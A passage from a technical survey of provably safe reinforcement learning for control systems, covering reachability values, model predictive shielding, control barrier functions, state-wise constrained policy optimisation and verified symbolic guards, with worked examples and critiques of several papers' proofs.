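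Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, remove the discount altogether. They divide a finite horizon into time slices and work backwards from the last one, where the value is simply the margin. In each slice, the update is

V(s, t) = min{ g(s), (1 − β) V(s, t + Δt) + β max V(s′, t) }

The later slice is already known and has weight 1 − β, so an error in the current slice shrinks by the factor β. This factor depends on the step sizes in time and along the system's motion, and is one half if they are equal. Lee and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the exact undiscounted value as both steps shrink to zero. They tested a neural version on systems with up to 40 dimensions. Its overall accuracy was competitive with earlier neural methods, and its safe-set boundaries were more accurate on the two systems where they were measured. The value covers only the chosen horizon,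 so a state that leads to failure just after the horizon ends still counts as safe. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) also needs no discount because it works within a bounded horizon.

### Certifying a value after training

A neural network trained with any of these updates still only approximates the safety value. If each round of a γ-contraction adds an error of up to 0.01, the total error can reach 0.01/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 1, as large as the safety margin in the earlier example. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) therefore treats a learned safety value as having no guarantee until someone verifies it.

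Sampling gives a probabilistic guarantee. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) finds a correction δ using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns errors on test samples into a bound. Only states whose learned value exceeds δ count as safe, and with a chosen confidence, at most a fraction ε of them are actually unsafe. For 95% confidence and ε = 1%, a simple test would be to run the safety policy from 299 random states in the set and require no failures, because a set with more than 1% unsafe states would pass less than 5% of the time. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) applies conformal prediction to safety values learned by reinforcement learning.

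The guarantee applies to a state drawn at random, but the states an agent visits depend on its policy. The unsafe 1% may lie along the edge of the safe set, where a car trained to go as fast as possible will spend much of its time. The car may then meet unsafe states far more than 1% of the time.

A large δ also discards many safe states. *ConDR* (2026) keeps more of them by training the network to err towards classifying states as unsafe, so that it needs a smaller correction afterwards.

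A hard guarantee requires checking every state rather than a sample. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) alternates between training the network and formally searching for any point where it violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation by more than a set tolerance. If the search finds one, training continues. If the search proves that no such point exists, the tolerance gives guaranteed inner and outer bounds on the reachable set. The method takes a lot of computation.

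*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on a similar procedure, in which a fast search looks for counterexamples and an exact optimisation method periodically tries to certify the whole candidate set. That procedure also learns the system's dynamics and safety function from data, so a successful certificate is a proof about these two learned models. It guarantees the real system's safety only if the models' errors can also be bounded.

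## Backup policies checked by simulation at every step

Certifying a learned safety value requires searching the whole state space, but a filter only has to check the next state. With a good simulator, it can run the backup policy from that state and check where the run ends. Bastani (2019) turned this idea into model predictive shielding (MPS) in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*.

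### One simulated action, then the backup

MPS needs a simulator, a learned policy, a backup policy and a small terminal set in which someone has already proved that the backup keeps the system safe forever. The filter goes through the same routine at every step:

1. It simulates the learned policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
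3. If the backup enters the terminal set without passing through a failure state, the system executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the backup's action.

For the car at 20 m and 10 m/s, with standing still as the terminal set, this routine accepts coasting and rejects accelerating, as the stopping-distance calculation did.

The safety proof shows by induction that a system that starts with a safe plan always has one. The filter accepts an action only after simulating a complete safe plan from the next state. At the next step, it tests a new proposed action. If the action passes, the system has a new plan. If it fails, the system takes the first action of the old plan, and the rest of that plan still works from there. A plan that has reached the terminal set never runs out, because the backup keeps the system in that set. Bastani assumes that every run starts in the terminal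 set, which guarantees an initial safe plan.

MPS never lets the system leave the backup's recoverable set, and it does this without computing the set. Computing the set on a grid requires a number of grid points that grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, whereas MPS simulates at most N + 1 steps per decision. If time runs short, the filter can stop the simulation and reject the action, which is always safe. MPS saves the most computation when a robot moves among obstacles. The obstacles' positions are part of the state, so a set computed in advance would have to cover every possible arrangement, while MPS simulates only the one the robot faces.

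The backup rarely has to finish its manoeuvre. A car that has braked for a second can return to the agent's control as soon as the agent proposes an action that passes the check.

### The small set that still needs a proof

A parked car is safe, but other machines are harder to keep at rest. A pole balanced upright on a moving cart topples at the slightest push, so the terminal set must include states near the upright position, and a controller must be able to steady the pole from all of them.

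Bastani uses a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal controller for a linear approximation of the system. The LQR comes with a function V(x) that measures the remaining penalty for returning to rest from state x. If V never increases under this controller at any state where V(x) ≤ ε, no run can leave that set of states. The remaining check is that the set contains no failure states.

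Both conditions are inequalities that must hold at infinitely many states. If the inequalities involve only polynomials, a program can try to write the relevant polynomial as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 is never negative because it equals (x − 1)² + 1. The equations of a cart and pole contain sines and cosines, so Bastani replaced them with a fifth-degree polynomial approximation. He acknowledges that the guarantee does not strictly hold for systems approximated this way.

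Outside the terminal set, a separate recovery policy tries to steer the system back into it. This policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, since the simulation tests the policy before the system relies on it.

In the cart-pole experiment, the agent had to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of upright. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the unshielded policy was always safe and moved the cart further than the shielded policy did. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost every state the unshielded policy visited was unsafe, while the shielded policy stayed safe. A filter without the learned recovery policy was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the terminal set.

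### What the simulator has to get right

Bastani's theorem assumes that the system is deterministic, that the simulator reproduces it exactly, and that the robot knows where the obstacles are. If obstacles move, the simulator must predict their paths as well.

When the model's error has a known limit, the filter can check the worst case. For the car, this takes one simulation with the weakest possible brakes. Most systems have no such obvious worst case, so a robust filter has to follow a set of possible states through the manoeuvre and require all of them to reach the terminal set. This preserves the hard guarantee, but the set of possible states tends to grow with every simulated step, so long recoveries become difficult to approve.

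A statistical filter instead simulates the backup manoeuvre many times with random disturbances and counts the failures. Showing with 99% confidence that the manoeuvre fails less than once in 1,000 attempts requires about 4,600 simulations without a failure. These simulations cover a single decision, and the remaining risk adds up over all the decisions in a run.

### Recoveries that make progress

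An emergency stop is safe but doesn't help with the task. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that must pass through an opening in a rotating circular wall. Whenever the robot comes too close to the wall, the MPS backup pushes it away, so the agent gets little chance to learn how to pass through.

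Their dynamic version, DMPS, calls a planner when a proposal fails the check. The planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest value of

r₀ + γr₁ + ⋯ + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

The rewards cover the next n steps, and Q is the agent's estimate of the return after that. The ordinary backup must be able to recover from every state in the plan. If the planner finds no plan that meets this condition, the backup takes over. Otherwise, the robot executes the plan's first action and then plans again. The safety proof stays the same because the planner only chooses actions that MPS would accept.

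The planner also helps with training. The agent records the rejected action with a large penalty, then records the planner's substitute with the reward it earned. The plans improve as the agent's value estimates improve.

Banerjee and colleagues measure how much return the recovery actions lose compared with the best possible actions. They prove that this loss is of order γⁿ, where n is the length of the plan, if the planner can search without limit. With γ = 0.99, a five-step plan reduces γⁿ only to 0.95, so the theorem explains little of how well a five-step planner performs in practice. That performance probably depends more on the quality of Q.

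Banerjee and colleagues tested five-step plans on 13 simulated tasks. In their results table, DMPS averaged 21 interventions per episode on the eight tasks with moving obstacles, and MPS averaged 90. In the hardest gate task, with a robot that could accelerate in any direction, DMPS finished with a return of 13.0 and MPS with −0.9. With only one gate, their returns were almost equal. Three methods that only discourage violations finished with negative returns on all eight moving-obstacle tasks, mostly because they learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

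Planning took 0.4 seconds per step on average, in unoptimised Python. A car at 10 m/s travels 4 m in that time, so it would need a faster planner or have to use its ordinary backup until the plan was ready. DMPS also needs an exact deterministic model, though Banerjee and colleagues expect that it can be extended to random dynamics, as MPS has been.

The gatekeeper filter, which Kim and colleagues compare with MPS, reduces interventions by changing when the backup takes over. MPS simulates the agent's policy for one step before switching to the backup. Gatekeeper also tries later switching times and picks the latest one that works. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 18 m behind a stalled lorry, and the agent proposes swerving into an empty lane, which takes 1.5 seconds. If each step lasts one second, MPS rejects the swerve because after one step the car would still be partly in its old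 lane, 8 m from the lorry and needing 10 m to stop. Gatekeeper can approve it by simulating two seconds of the agent's driving and then braking in the empty lane. The car must then complete the swerve, because braking halfway through would no longer prevent a crash.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper allows the agent's action wherever MPS does, because MPS is the special case of gatekeeper with a single switching time. How many more actions gatekeeper allows depends on how far ahead it searches.

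### Control barrier functions

MPS either accepts an action or replaces it, even if a small correction would be enough. A control barrier function (CBF) makes such corrections possible. It is a function h(x) that is zero or more inside an invariant safe set and negative outside it. At every state in the set, some available action a must satisfy

ḣ(x, a) ≥ −k h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the action, and k is a positive constant. The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of k h. The condition lets h fall at a rate of at most k h. After t seconds, h is at least e^(−kt) times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

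For the car, h = d − v²/10 works. Its rate of change is −v − va/5. At 20 m and 10 m/s, h is 10 m, and with k = 1 per second the condition becomes −10 − 2a ≥ −10, or a ≤ 0, so the car may coast but not accelerate. When h reaches zero, the condition permits only full braking. A smaller k makes the filter intervene earlier. With k = 0.5 per second, the car in the same state would already have to brake at 2.5 m/s², although coasting for another second would be safe.

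The condition is linear in the action if the system's equations of motion are too, as the car's are in its acceleration. Such systems are called "control-affine". The filter can then find the closest permitted action by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints. Computers solve small quadratic programs in well under a millisecond.

Finding h is the difficult part. Using the distance d alone doesn't work, because d changes at the rate −v whatever the current acceleration, so the condition would not limit the acceleration. The function has to account for stopping distance, and for a complicated machine there may be no known formula for that distance.

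### A barrier computed from the backup

A backup control barrier function computes h(x) by simulating the backup policy from x. The value is the smaller of the lowest safety margin along the run and the margin by which the run ends inside the terminal set. For the car with full braking as its backup, this again gives d − v²/10.

A minimum is awkward to differentiate, so the filter applies a separate condition to each moment of the simulated run. To do this, it calculates how much each predicted state would shift if the present state changed slightly. After τ seconds of full braking, the car's predicted distance from the wall is d − vτ + 2.5τ², until it stops. Choosing acceleration a now instead of full braking reduces that distance at the rate τ(a + 5). The condition for that moment is therefore

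τ(a + 5) ≤ k (d − vτ + 2.5τ²)

At 20 m and 10 m/s with k = 1, the condition at τ = 1 allows accelerations up to 7.5 m/s². The condition at τ = 2, when the simulated car comes to rest, allows only a ≤ 0. The acceleration must satisfy the condition at every moment, so the car may coast but not speed up, as with the exact formula.

Full braking makes the left-hand side zero, so it satisfies all these conditions as long as the predicted distances are not negative. More generally, the backup's action meets all the constraints anywhere in the recoverable set, so the quadratic program always has a solution there. Kim and colleagues point out that the system executes this solution and never needs to execute the backup itself.

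### A recovery policy that needs no proof of its own

How much the filter restricts the task policy depends on the backup policy, and hand-designed backups can often recover from only a small part of the viability kernel. PS2-RL, the method in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), trains the backup first and then trains the task policy with the filter built in.

It starts with a certified base set, which has the same role as Bastani's terminal set. An LQR controller holds the system near a steady state, and the base set is an ellipsoid around that state. The ellipsoid must contain no failure states, the controller must stay within the actuators' limits, and the true nonlinear motion must never carry the system out of the ellipsoid. The paper proves that a small enough ellipsoid always meets these requirements under standard conditions. For the sets used in the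 experiments, it gives figures that confirm the first two requirements but none for the third.

When the system is outside the base set, a neural network steers it back. In training, an attempt has value β^N, with β just below 1, if the system reaches the base set safely in N steps, and zero if it fails. This favours fast recoveries, which matter because the filter simulates the backup for only one or two seconds.

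The network needs no proof because the filter simulates it from each state where it might be needed. A badly trained network recovers from fewer states, which makes the filter stricter but can't cause the filter to accept an unsafe plan. The same argument applies to Bastani's recovery policy.

In the lane-keeping task, the learned network recovered from 33% of the tested states within one second, compared with 23% for a hand-designed controller. In a quadrotor task, it raised the share from 60% to 84%, and from 36% to 69% for states just below the ceiling. In a further test that gave the car three seconds to recover, the learned set at 5 m/s covered 98% of the viability kernel computed on a grid.

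### Training through the filter

The second phase freezes the backup and trains a separate network for the task. A projection layer solves the quadratic program and replaces the network's output with the nearest permitted action. The layer also calculates how this action would change if the network's output changed, so the learning algorithm can improve the action the system executes instead of the one the network proposed.

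The safety theorem holds for any task network, trained or not, if the run starts in the recoverable set. When the safety layer was switched off after training, the drone with the best quadrotor policy flew above the ceiling in every episode, by 49 cm on average. A policy trained without the layer was safe in every episode once the layer was added, but training through the layer reduced the position error by 45%.

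PS2-RL's optimality claim is narrower than its safety claim. The theorem compares the best policy that satisfies the backup's constraints with the best safe policy overall. The constrained policy can have a lower return because the best safe policy may visit states from which the backup cannot recover. The constraints also limit how fast a policy can approach the boundary, so they may exclude a safe policy that never leaves the recoverable set. The two returns are equal if some best safe policy satisfies the constraints.

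The theorem also takes the best certified policy as given. The paper proves that a sufficiently large network with the projection layer can approximate any continuous certified policy arbitrarily closely, so the layer doesn't prevent the network from approximating the best one. The proof doesn't establish whether training under a filter will find it.

### Lane keeping and a flying loop

Both experiments reward the agent for following a path that leaves the safe region. In the first, a simple vehicle is rewarded for following a wave that swings 2.5 m to either side, but it must stay within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane. In the second, the path for a quadrotor with ten state dimensions is a vertical loop with a full flip. The top of the loop is 3.5 m high, above the 3 m ceiling.

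The table gives each method's typical distance from the path and its share of safe episodes, from ten trained policies with 1,000 test episodes each.

| Method | Vehicle: sideways error | Vehicle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
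| MPS | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Explicit barrier function (CBF-RL) | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| High penalty for violations | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Low penalty for violations | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Average-cost constraint (SAC-Lagrangian) | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Average-cost constraint (CPO) | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

Among the methods that were always safe, PS2-RL with the learned backup followed the path most closely, with a sideways error of 0.53 m. This is a good result because the path leaves the lane, so a vehicle that stays in the lane cannot get its error below 0.35 m. The vehicle held its speed less accurately than with the hand-designed backup, but speed counted for much less in the reward.

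The setup of some comparisons favours PS2-RL. The quadrotor's explicit barrier function could adjust only the drone's thrust, not its tilt. MPS used a task policy trained without its filter, so its larger errors reflect both the filter and the training.

MPS had violations in the lane-keeping task, although Bastani's theorem rules them out when its assumptions hold. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* suggests that rapid switching between the two policies caused them. The starting states may also have contributed. Every method used the same sampler, which accepted states from which PS2-RL's backup could recover. MPS had its own recovery policy, which may have failed from some of those states.

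On one graphics processor, training the recovery policy took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor, while training the task policies took 4.4 hours and 12.8 hours, respectively. Once trained, the quadrotor's policy and filter needed 0.62 of the 20 milliseconds available for each decision. Adding two walls to an environment that already had a ceiling raised the number of constraints from 110 to 312, but decision time rose only to 0.82 milliseconds. The quadrotor still followed its path with an error of 0.74 m and no recorded violations.

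The computation needed to simulate the backup grows roughly with the cube of the number of state dimensions, far more slowly than the computation needed for a grid. But PS2-RL's guarantee requires an exact, deterministic, control-affine model, and the paper reports no tests on hardware.

### Between the checked moments

The safety theorem requires the constraints to hold at every moment of the simulated backup run, which amounts to infinitely many constraints. The program used in practice applies them at only 21 moments for the vehicle and 101 for the quadrotor. The backup's path could therefore leave the safe region between two of these moments without the filter detecting it.

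This gap is small for the quadrotor's height. The moments are 0.02 seconds apart and the quadrotor's vertical acceleration never exceeds five times gravity, so the path can rise at most 2.5 mm above the higher of two neighbouring points. Lowering the ceiling by that amount in the program would cover the predicted heights, but the theorem also requires the limits on the *action* from all the moments in between. A larger margin could allow for those limits, given a bound on how quickly they change, but the published constraints contain no such margin.

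A similar gap arises because the filter holds each action until the next decision. With k = 2, the barrier condition allows the car at 20 m and 10 m/s to accelerate at 2 m/s². A filter that acted continuously would soon reverse this decision, but if the car holds the acceleration for a full second, it can no longer stop in time. The paper cites earlier results showing that sufficiently frequent decisions solve this problem for smooth systems, but it doesn't calculate how frequent they must be for the vehicle or the quadrotor.

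The smoothness assumption is doubtful at the edge of the base set, where control passes abruptly from the neural network to the LQR controller. The solver that computes the action also stops at a small numerical tolerance or after 30 iterations. All these errors may be harmless in practice, and the tests found no violations in 10,000 episodes of either task. But the tests recorded the state only at the control steps, so they could not detect a brief violation between steps.

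## State-wise constraints built into policy optimisation

A safety backup depends on predicting where each action leads, which is hard to do well for a walking robot whose feet strike the ground and slip. Many researchers therefore leave out the backup and write the strict constraint into the learning problem, so no filter corrects the agent's actions.

Most of these methods build on constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017 for the constrained MDP. At each step, CPO uses data from the current policy to estimate the return and expected cost of similar policies, then picks the best one within a "trust region", the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be reliable. An exact update would keep the expected cost within its budget, but it takes too much computation, so the practical version uses a first-order approximation.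 Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* that this approximation can break the constraint during training. Lagrangian methods can also violate the constraint while their penalty weights are still settling.

### Turning the worst cost into a sum

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (SCPO; Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapts CPO to state-wise constraints. A separate constraint for every transition would make the computation grow almost with the cube of the episode length, so SCPO constrains only the highest cost in each episode. CPO's theory covers sums of costs, not maxima. To express the maximum as a sum, SCPO adds the highest cost so far, M, to the state and counts a step with cost C as max{C − M, 0}, the amount, if any, by which C exceeds M.

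Suppose the cost is a robot's depth inside a forbidden circle, in centimetres:

| Step | Depth | Worst depth before this step | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The charges add up to 5, the worst depth of the episode. M has to be part of the state because the charge for being 3 cm deep depends on how deep the robot has already been.

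The expected sum of the charges, J(π), is the expected worst cost of an episode under policy π. For a new policy π′ and an episode with steps 0 to H, SCPO's central theorem states that

J(π′) ≤ J(π) + Σ over t of E[ A(s_t, a) + 2(H + 1) ε · TV(s_t) ]

The states come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. The advantage A measures how much an action raises the expected future cost compared with the old policy's average behaviour. The total variation, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of actions, and ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. The first term estimates the change in cost over the states the old policy visits. The second allows for the new policy visiting different states, and it grows with H because a change at one step can affect all later steps.

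SCPO limits the difference between the policies to δ, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and replaces the second term with 2(H + 1)ε√(δ/2). An update that meets the resulting constraint should have an expected worst cost of at most the limit w. This replacement appears to omit a factor of √(H + 1), which is about 32 for an episode of 1,000 steps. The inequality that links the two measures of difference holds for an average over steps, but the paper applies it to a sum. The theorem is unaffected, but a safe update would have to be considerably more cautious than one that only meets the printed constraint.

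### What a limit on the expected worst cost allows

A limit on the expected worst cost is stricter than a limit on the expected cost of each step. When a collision costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected worst cost is the chance of at least one collision in the episode, so SCPO's constraint becomes a chance constraint. An independent 1% risk of collision at each of 100 steps gives an expected worst cost of 0.63, although the expected cost of each step is only 0.01. The constraint permits more when costs are graded. For example, a limit of 1 cm on the expected worst depth allows the robot to go 1 cm deep in every episode, or 1 m deep in one episode out of a hundred.

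This constraint is weaker than the hard one in Zhao and colleagues' survey from the same year, although both papers use the name "state-wise constrained MDP". The SCPO paper states that violations remain possible after training.

The SCPO experiments set the limit to zero for every method. SCPO's constraint and CPO's then both rule out every violation, as with a zero budget in the constrained MDP. SCPO's advantage in these tests must therefore come from how the policy learns to approach the constraint, not from a stricter constraint. One possible reason is that SCPO doesn't discount late violations.

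Zhao and colleagues compared SCPO with CPO, Lagrangian methods and others on 14 tasks in which simulated robots had to reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting pillars. On most of the tasks they describe, SCPO brought the average cost per episode close to zero without giving up reward, and the other methods did not. On the humanoid, SCPO had the lowest cost per step, but it took longer routes around the hazards and so had a higher cost per episode than several other methods.

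The "close to zero" result still includes some violations. In one task with eight hazards, Zhao and colleagues put the expected worst cost during training between 0.01 and 0.05. The estimated upper bound also overlapped with the true value early in training, which they attribute to approximation errors.

### Limiting the spread as well as the average

An average can hide rare but severe violations. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore also constrain the variance. Their method, ASCPO, requires

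E + kV ≤ w

where E and V are the mean and variance of an episode's worst cost and k is a number that the designer chooses. A standard inequality, valid for any distribution, shows that the worst cost stays below E + kV with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²V + 1).

Suppose the worst cost has a standard deviation of 0.1, so V is 0.01. With k = 10, the guaranteed probability is only 50%. With k = 100, it rises to 99%, but kV is then 1, so the mean has to be ten standard deviations below the limit. If the worst cost were known to follow a normal distribution, 2.3 standard deviations would be enough for 99%, but the guarantee needs a larger margin because it assumes nothing about the distribution's shape.

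To give one probability for all policies, the theorem assumes that the variance never falls below some positive minimum. This assumption fails if a perfectly safe policy exists, because the worst cost of such a policy is zero in every episode and so has no variance. The minimum is then zero, and so is the guaranteed probability. The experiments again use a limit of zero, which only a policy with zero mean and zero variance can meet, so the assumption excludes every policy that would satisfy their constraint.

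The proof also appears to have a gap. It derives variance bounds for discounted costs and then lets the discount factor γ approach 1. One term contains (γ − γ^h)/(1 − γ)², which diverges in that limit, but the printed undiscounted bound replaces it with a multiple of h(1 − h). This is negative for any horizon h longer than one step, so a larger policy change could tighten the bound. An earlier line of the derivation has a finite limit, so the gap looks repairable.

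The working code treats two quantities in the bound as constants to tune. It also replaces the theory's maxima over states with averages, because the maxima made training erratic. The number it constrains is therefore not a proven upper bound.

Zhao and colleagues report that, on 19 tasks with seven kinds of robot, ASCPO generally reached near-zero cost faster than SCPO and ten other algorithms, and kept down both the mean and the highest episode costs. However, a projection-based variant of CPO had a lower cost per step on a drone task, though it gained reward slowly, and a Lagrangian method also had a good cost per step on three other tasks.

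The paper's overall score divides plain reinforcement learning's cost by each method's own cost, so a method with no violations would have an infinite score. ASCPO's average score over all 19 tasks is finite, which suggests that some violations remained in each task. The paper's most detailed analysis of the distribution of costs used 250 episodes on a swimming robot. Even if none of those episodes had contained a violation, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 1.2%.

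### Keeping every policy update safe

SCPO and ASCPO usually start from a policy that breaks the constraint. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés look for "anytime" safety, in which every policy along the way satisfies it. They treat the policy's parameters as a moving point and apply a condition to each change ξ:

αC + ∇C · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

Here C is the expected total cost minus its limit, so negative values are safe, and α and β are positive. The first two terms are the control-barrier condition, with the policy's parameters in place of the machine's state. The third term accounts for C rising faster than its slope indicates. If C is −0.5, its slope is 2 and α is 1, a single parameter could increase by up to 0.25 without the third term and up to 0.22 with it, if β is 2. The algorithm picks the permitted change closest to the direction that improves the return fastest.

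The method estimates C and its slope from sampled episodes, so the guarantee is statistical. Mestres and colleagues calculate how many episodes are enough for a safe policy to remain safe after an update, with any chosen probability. They also prove that the policies converge to points where no small permitted change improves the return to first order. The method can reuse episodes from earlier policies, so it needs fewer new ones.

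A policy is "safe" here if its expected total cost is within its limit. With a suitable cost, this also bounds the chance of leaving a safe set. If each step outside the set costs 1, any violation in the first T steps adds at least γ^T to the discounted total, so limiting the expected total to γ^T δ limits the chance of such a violation to δ. The printed cost adds γ^T δ instead of subtracting it, which would make the constraint impossible to meet. With γ = 0.99, T = 500 and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.000066, and estimating a cost that precisely takes very many episodes.

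*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) requires each update to both raise the return and lower the risk. For a deterministic policy, the risk measure is zero exactly when the policy stays safe forever. In its simplest form, the measure equals γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation.

The direction that raises the return often also raises the risk. When it does, the method takes the direction that raises the return and the direction that lowers the risk, and removes from each the part that opposes the other. Suppose the return improves fastest along (1, 0) and the risk falls fastest along (−1, 1). The corrected directions are (0.5, 0.5), which raises the return and leaves the risk unchanged, and (0, 1), which lowers the risk and leaves the return unchanged. Any mixture of these directions improves both return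 and risk, provided the step is small enough.

Assuming exact gradients, the proof shows that average risk falls to a chosen level within a bounded number of updates, but not that every starting state becomes safe. In an emergency-braking task, the learned policy was safe from every state tested and came within 1.05% of the best possible result on average. On four harder control tasks, Hao and colleagues report low but nonzero violation rates.

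### Constraints learned from images

State-wise constraints are harder to enforce when the agent sees only camera images and doesn't know where the hazards are. In *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) train one network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and others to predict how those numbers change and whether they describe a safe state. The policy can then practise on predicted episodes, which reduces the number of real mistakes.

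Another network learns a function B that resembles a control barrier function. Training penalises breaches of the barrier conditions on predicted data, but this doesn't ensure that they hold everywhere. The limit on how fast B may fall also applies only to the average next state. If an action sends a robot into a hazard on its left or a hazard on its right with equal probability, the average position lies safely between them, so the action can satisfy the limit.

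Zhan and colleagues say that the method has no formal guarantee, because images show only part of the true state. On a standard set of simulated tasks, it had far fewer violations during training than existing methods, with a similar return. Unlike VSRL's object detector, it doesn't require anyone to specify the hazards in advance, but it needs a sensor that reports each violation so that it can learn from the reports.

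### Violations during learning

The SCPO paper points out that no method can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. An agent facing two untried buttons, one of them fatal, has no safe way to find out which is which. Theory can still limit how often such mistakes happen.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) bounds the total violation for problems with finitely many states. The total includes violations at every step, and safe steps don't offset them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total after T steps in a problem with S states grows no faster than √(ST). With 100 states, √(ST) is 10,000 after a million steps and 20,000 after four million, so the bound per step halves. The paper also proves a lower bound that grows in the same way with S and T, so no algorithm can do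 fundamentally better on all such problems. The upper bound doesn't guarantee that violations ever stop, and the result doesn't extend to neural networks.

The implicit safe set algorithm, from the same research group as SCPO, recovers a hard guarantee by adding a filter. It needs a black-box simulator that returns the next state for any state and action, but not the equations of motion. A designer chooses a safety index, a function that is positive when the system is in danger. For the car in front of the wall, v²/10 − d would work. At each step the filter uses the simulator to find an action that keeps the index at or below zero, or lowers it if it is already positive. If such an action always exists and the simulator matches the real system, the usual induction argument applies. The ASCPO paper counts such simulators as prior knowledge of the dynamics, so this guarantee doesn't contradict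 the impossibility claim.

*Learn With Imagination* (2023) combines the two approaches. During training, a filter projects unsafe actions onto the safe set, and the algorithm records the "imaginary" violations that the policy's own actions would have caused. It then constrains these violations as SCPO does, so that the policy learns to be safe without the filter, which is removed for evaluation. The policy is therefore best protected during training, and the trained policy alone has only the weaker guarantee of constrained optimisation.

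### Whether doing without a model is worth the loss of proof

No filter-free method comes with a proof that the trained network obeys its constraint, because the theorems cover idealised updates and the code uses samples and approximations. Defenders can reply that a hard guarantee needs a model, and that these methods train robots for which nobody has a verified backup, such as a simulated humanoid with 17 controls. They can add that a filter with a poor model may do no better. In the SCPO experiments, two methods that filtered actions with learned safety estimates also failed to reach near-zero cost.

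This reply is less convincing for the published experiments than for the problem in general. SCPO and ASCPO learned in simulators, and a simulator is the black-box model that the implicit safe set algorithm needs. A filter would still require a suitable safety index, which may be hard to design for a humanoid, but a model was available. Doing without a model matters most when the agent learns on the physical machine, where every violation during training happens in the real world. The ASCPO comparison trained each policy for six million steps. At 50 decisions per second, that is 33 hours of operation, much of it under policies that still violate the constraint.

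As with learned safety values, sampling can bound a finished policy's failure rate, regardless of how it was trained. If 3,000 independent test episodes contain no violations, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. For many uses, this bound is more informative than one on an idealised update, but a claim about every state requires analysing the network itself.

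## Verifying the learned controller itself

Online backup checks and theorem-proved limits treat the network as a black box and correct its actions when they are unsafe. Another approach is to prove that the network's own actions are safe, so that it needs no supervisor while it runs, or needs one only where the proof fails. This is hard because a network has thousands of parameters with no individual meaning, and every training update changes them, so a proof about the network before an update does not carry over to the updated network.

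*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best verifiers of the time could not verify any network from its tasks within half an hour. The paper's system, REVEL, therefore verifies a much simpler policy and uses it to guard the network.

### A guard simple enough to verify

REVEL's simple policy, g, is "symbolic", meaning it is a short formula instead of a network. It divides the state space into regions with straight boundaries and applies one linear rule in each. The verifier searches for an invariant safe set φ that contains every starting state and that the system never leaves under g, assuming a worst-case model of the environment. REVEL then filters the network's actions in the usual way, with g as the backup policy.

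What REVEL adds is a cycle that rebuilds the guard during learning:

1. A network learns to imitate g, so the agent starts the cycle roughly as good as its guard.
2. The network improves through ordinary reinforcement learning. The guard and its invariant stay fixed, so the combined policy stays safe whatever the network learns.
3. The algorithm searches for a new symbolic policy that imitates the combined policy as closely as possible, and the verifier finds an invariant for it.

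Anderson and colleagues call these steps lifting, updating and projecting. Projecting takes the most computation. In this step, the algorithm splits a region in two and adjusts the linear rule in each half. Before each adjustment, the verifier finds a box around the current rule's coefficients in which every rule is safe, so each proof covers only a small neighbourhood of policies. If the adjustment leaves the box, the algorithm moves the coefficients back to the nearest point inside.

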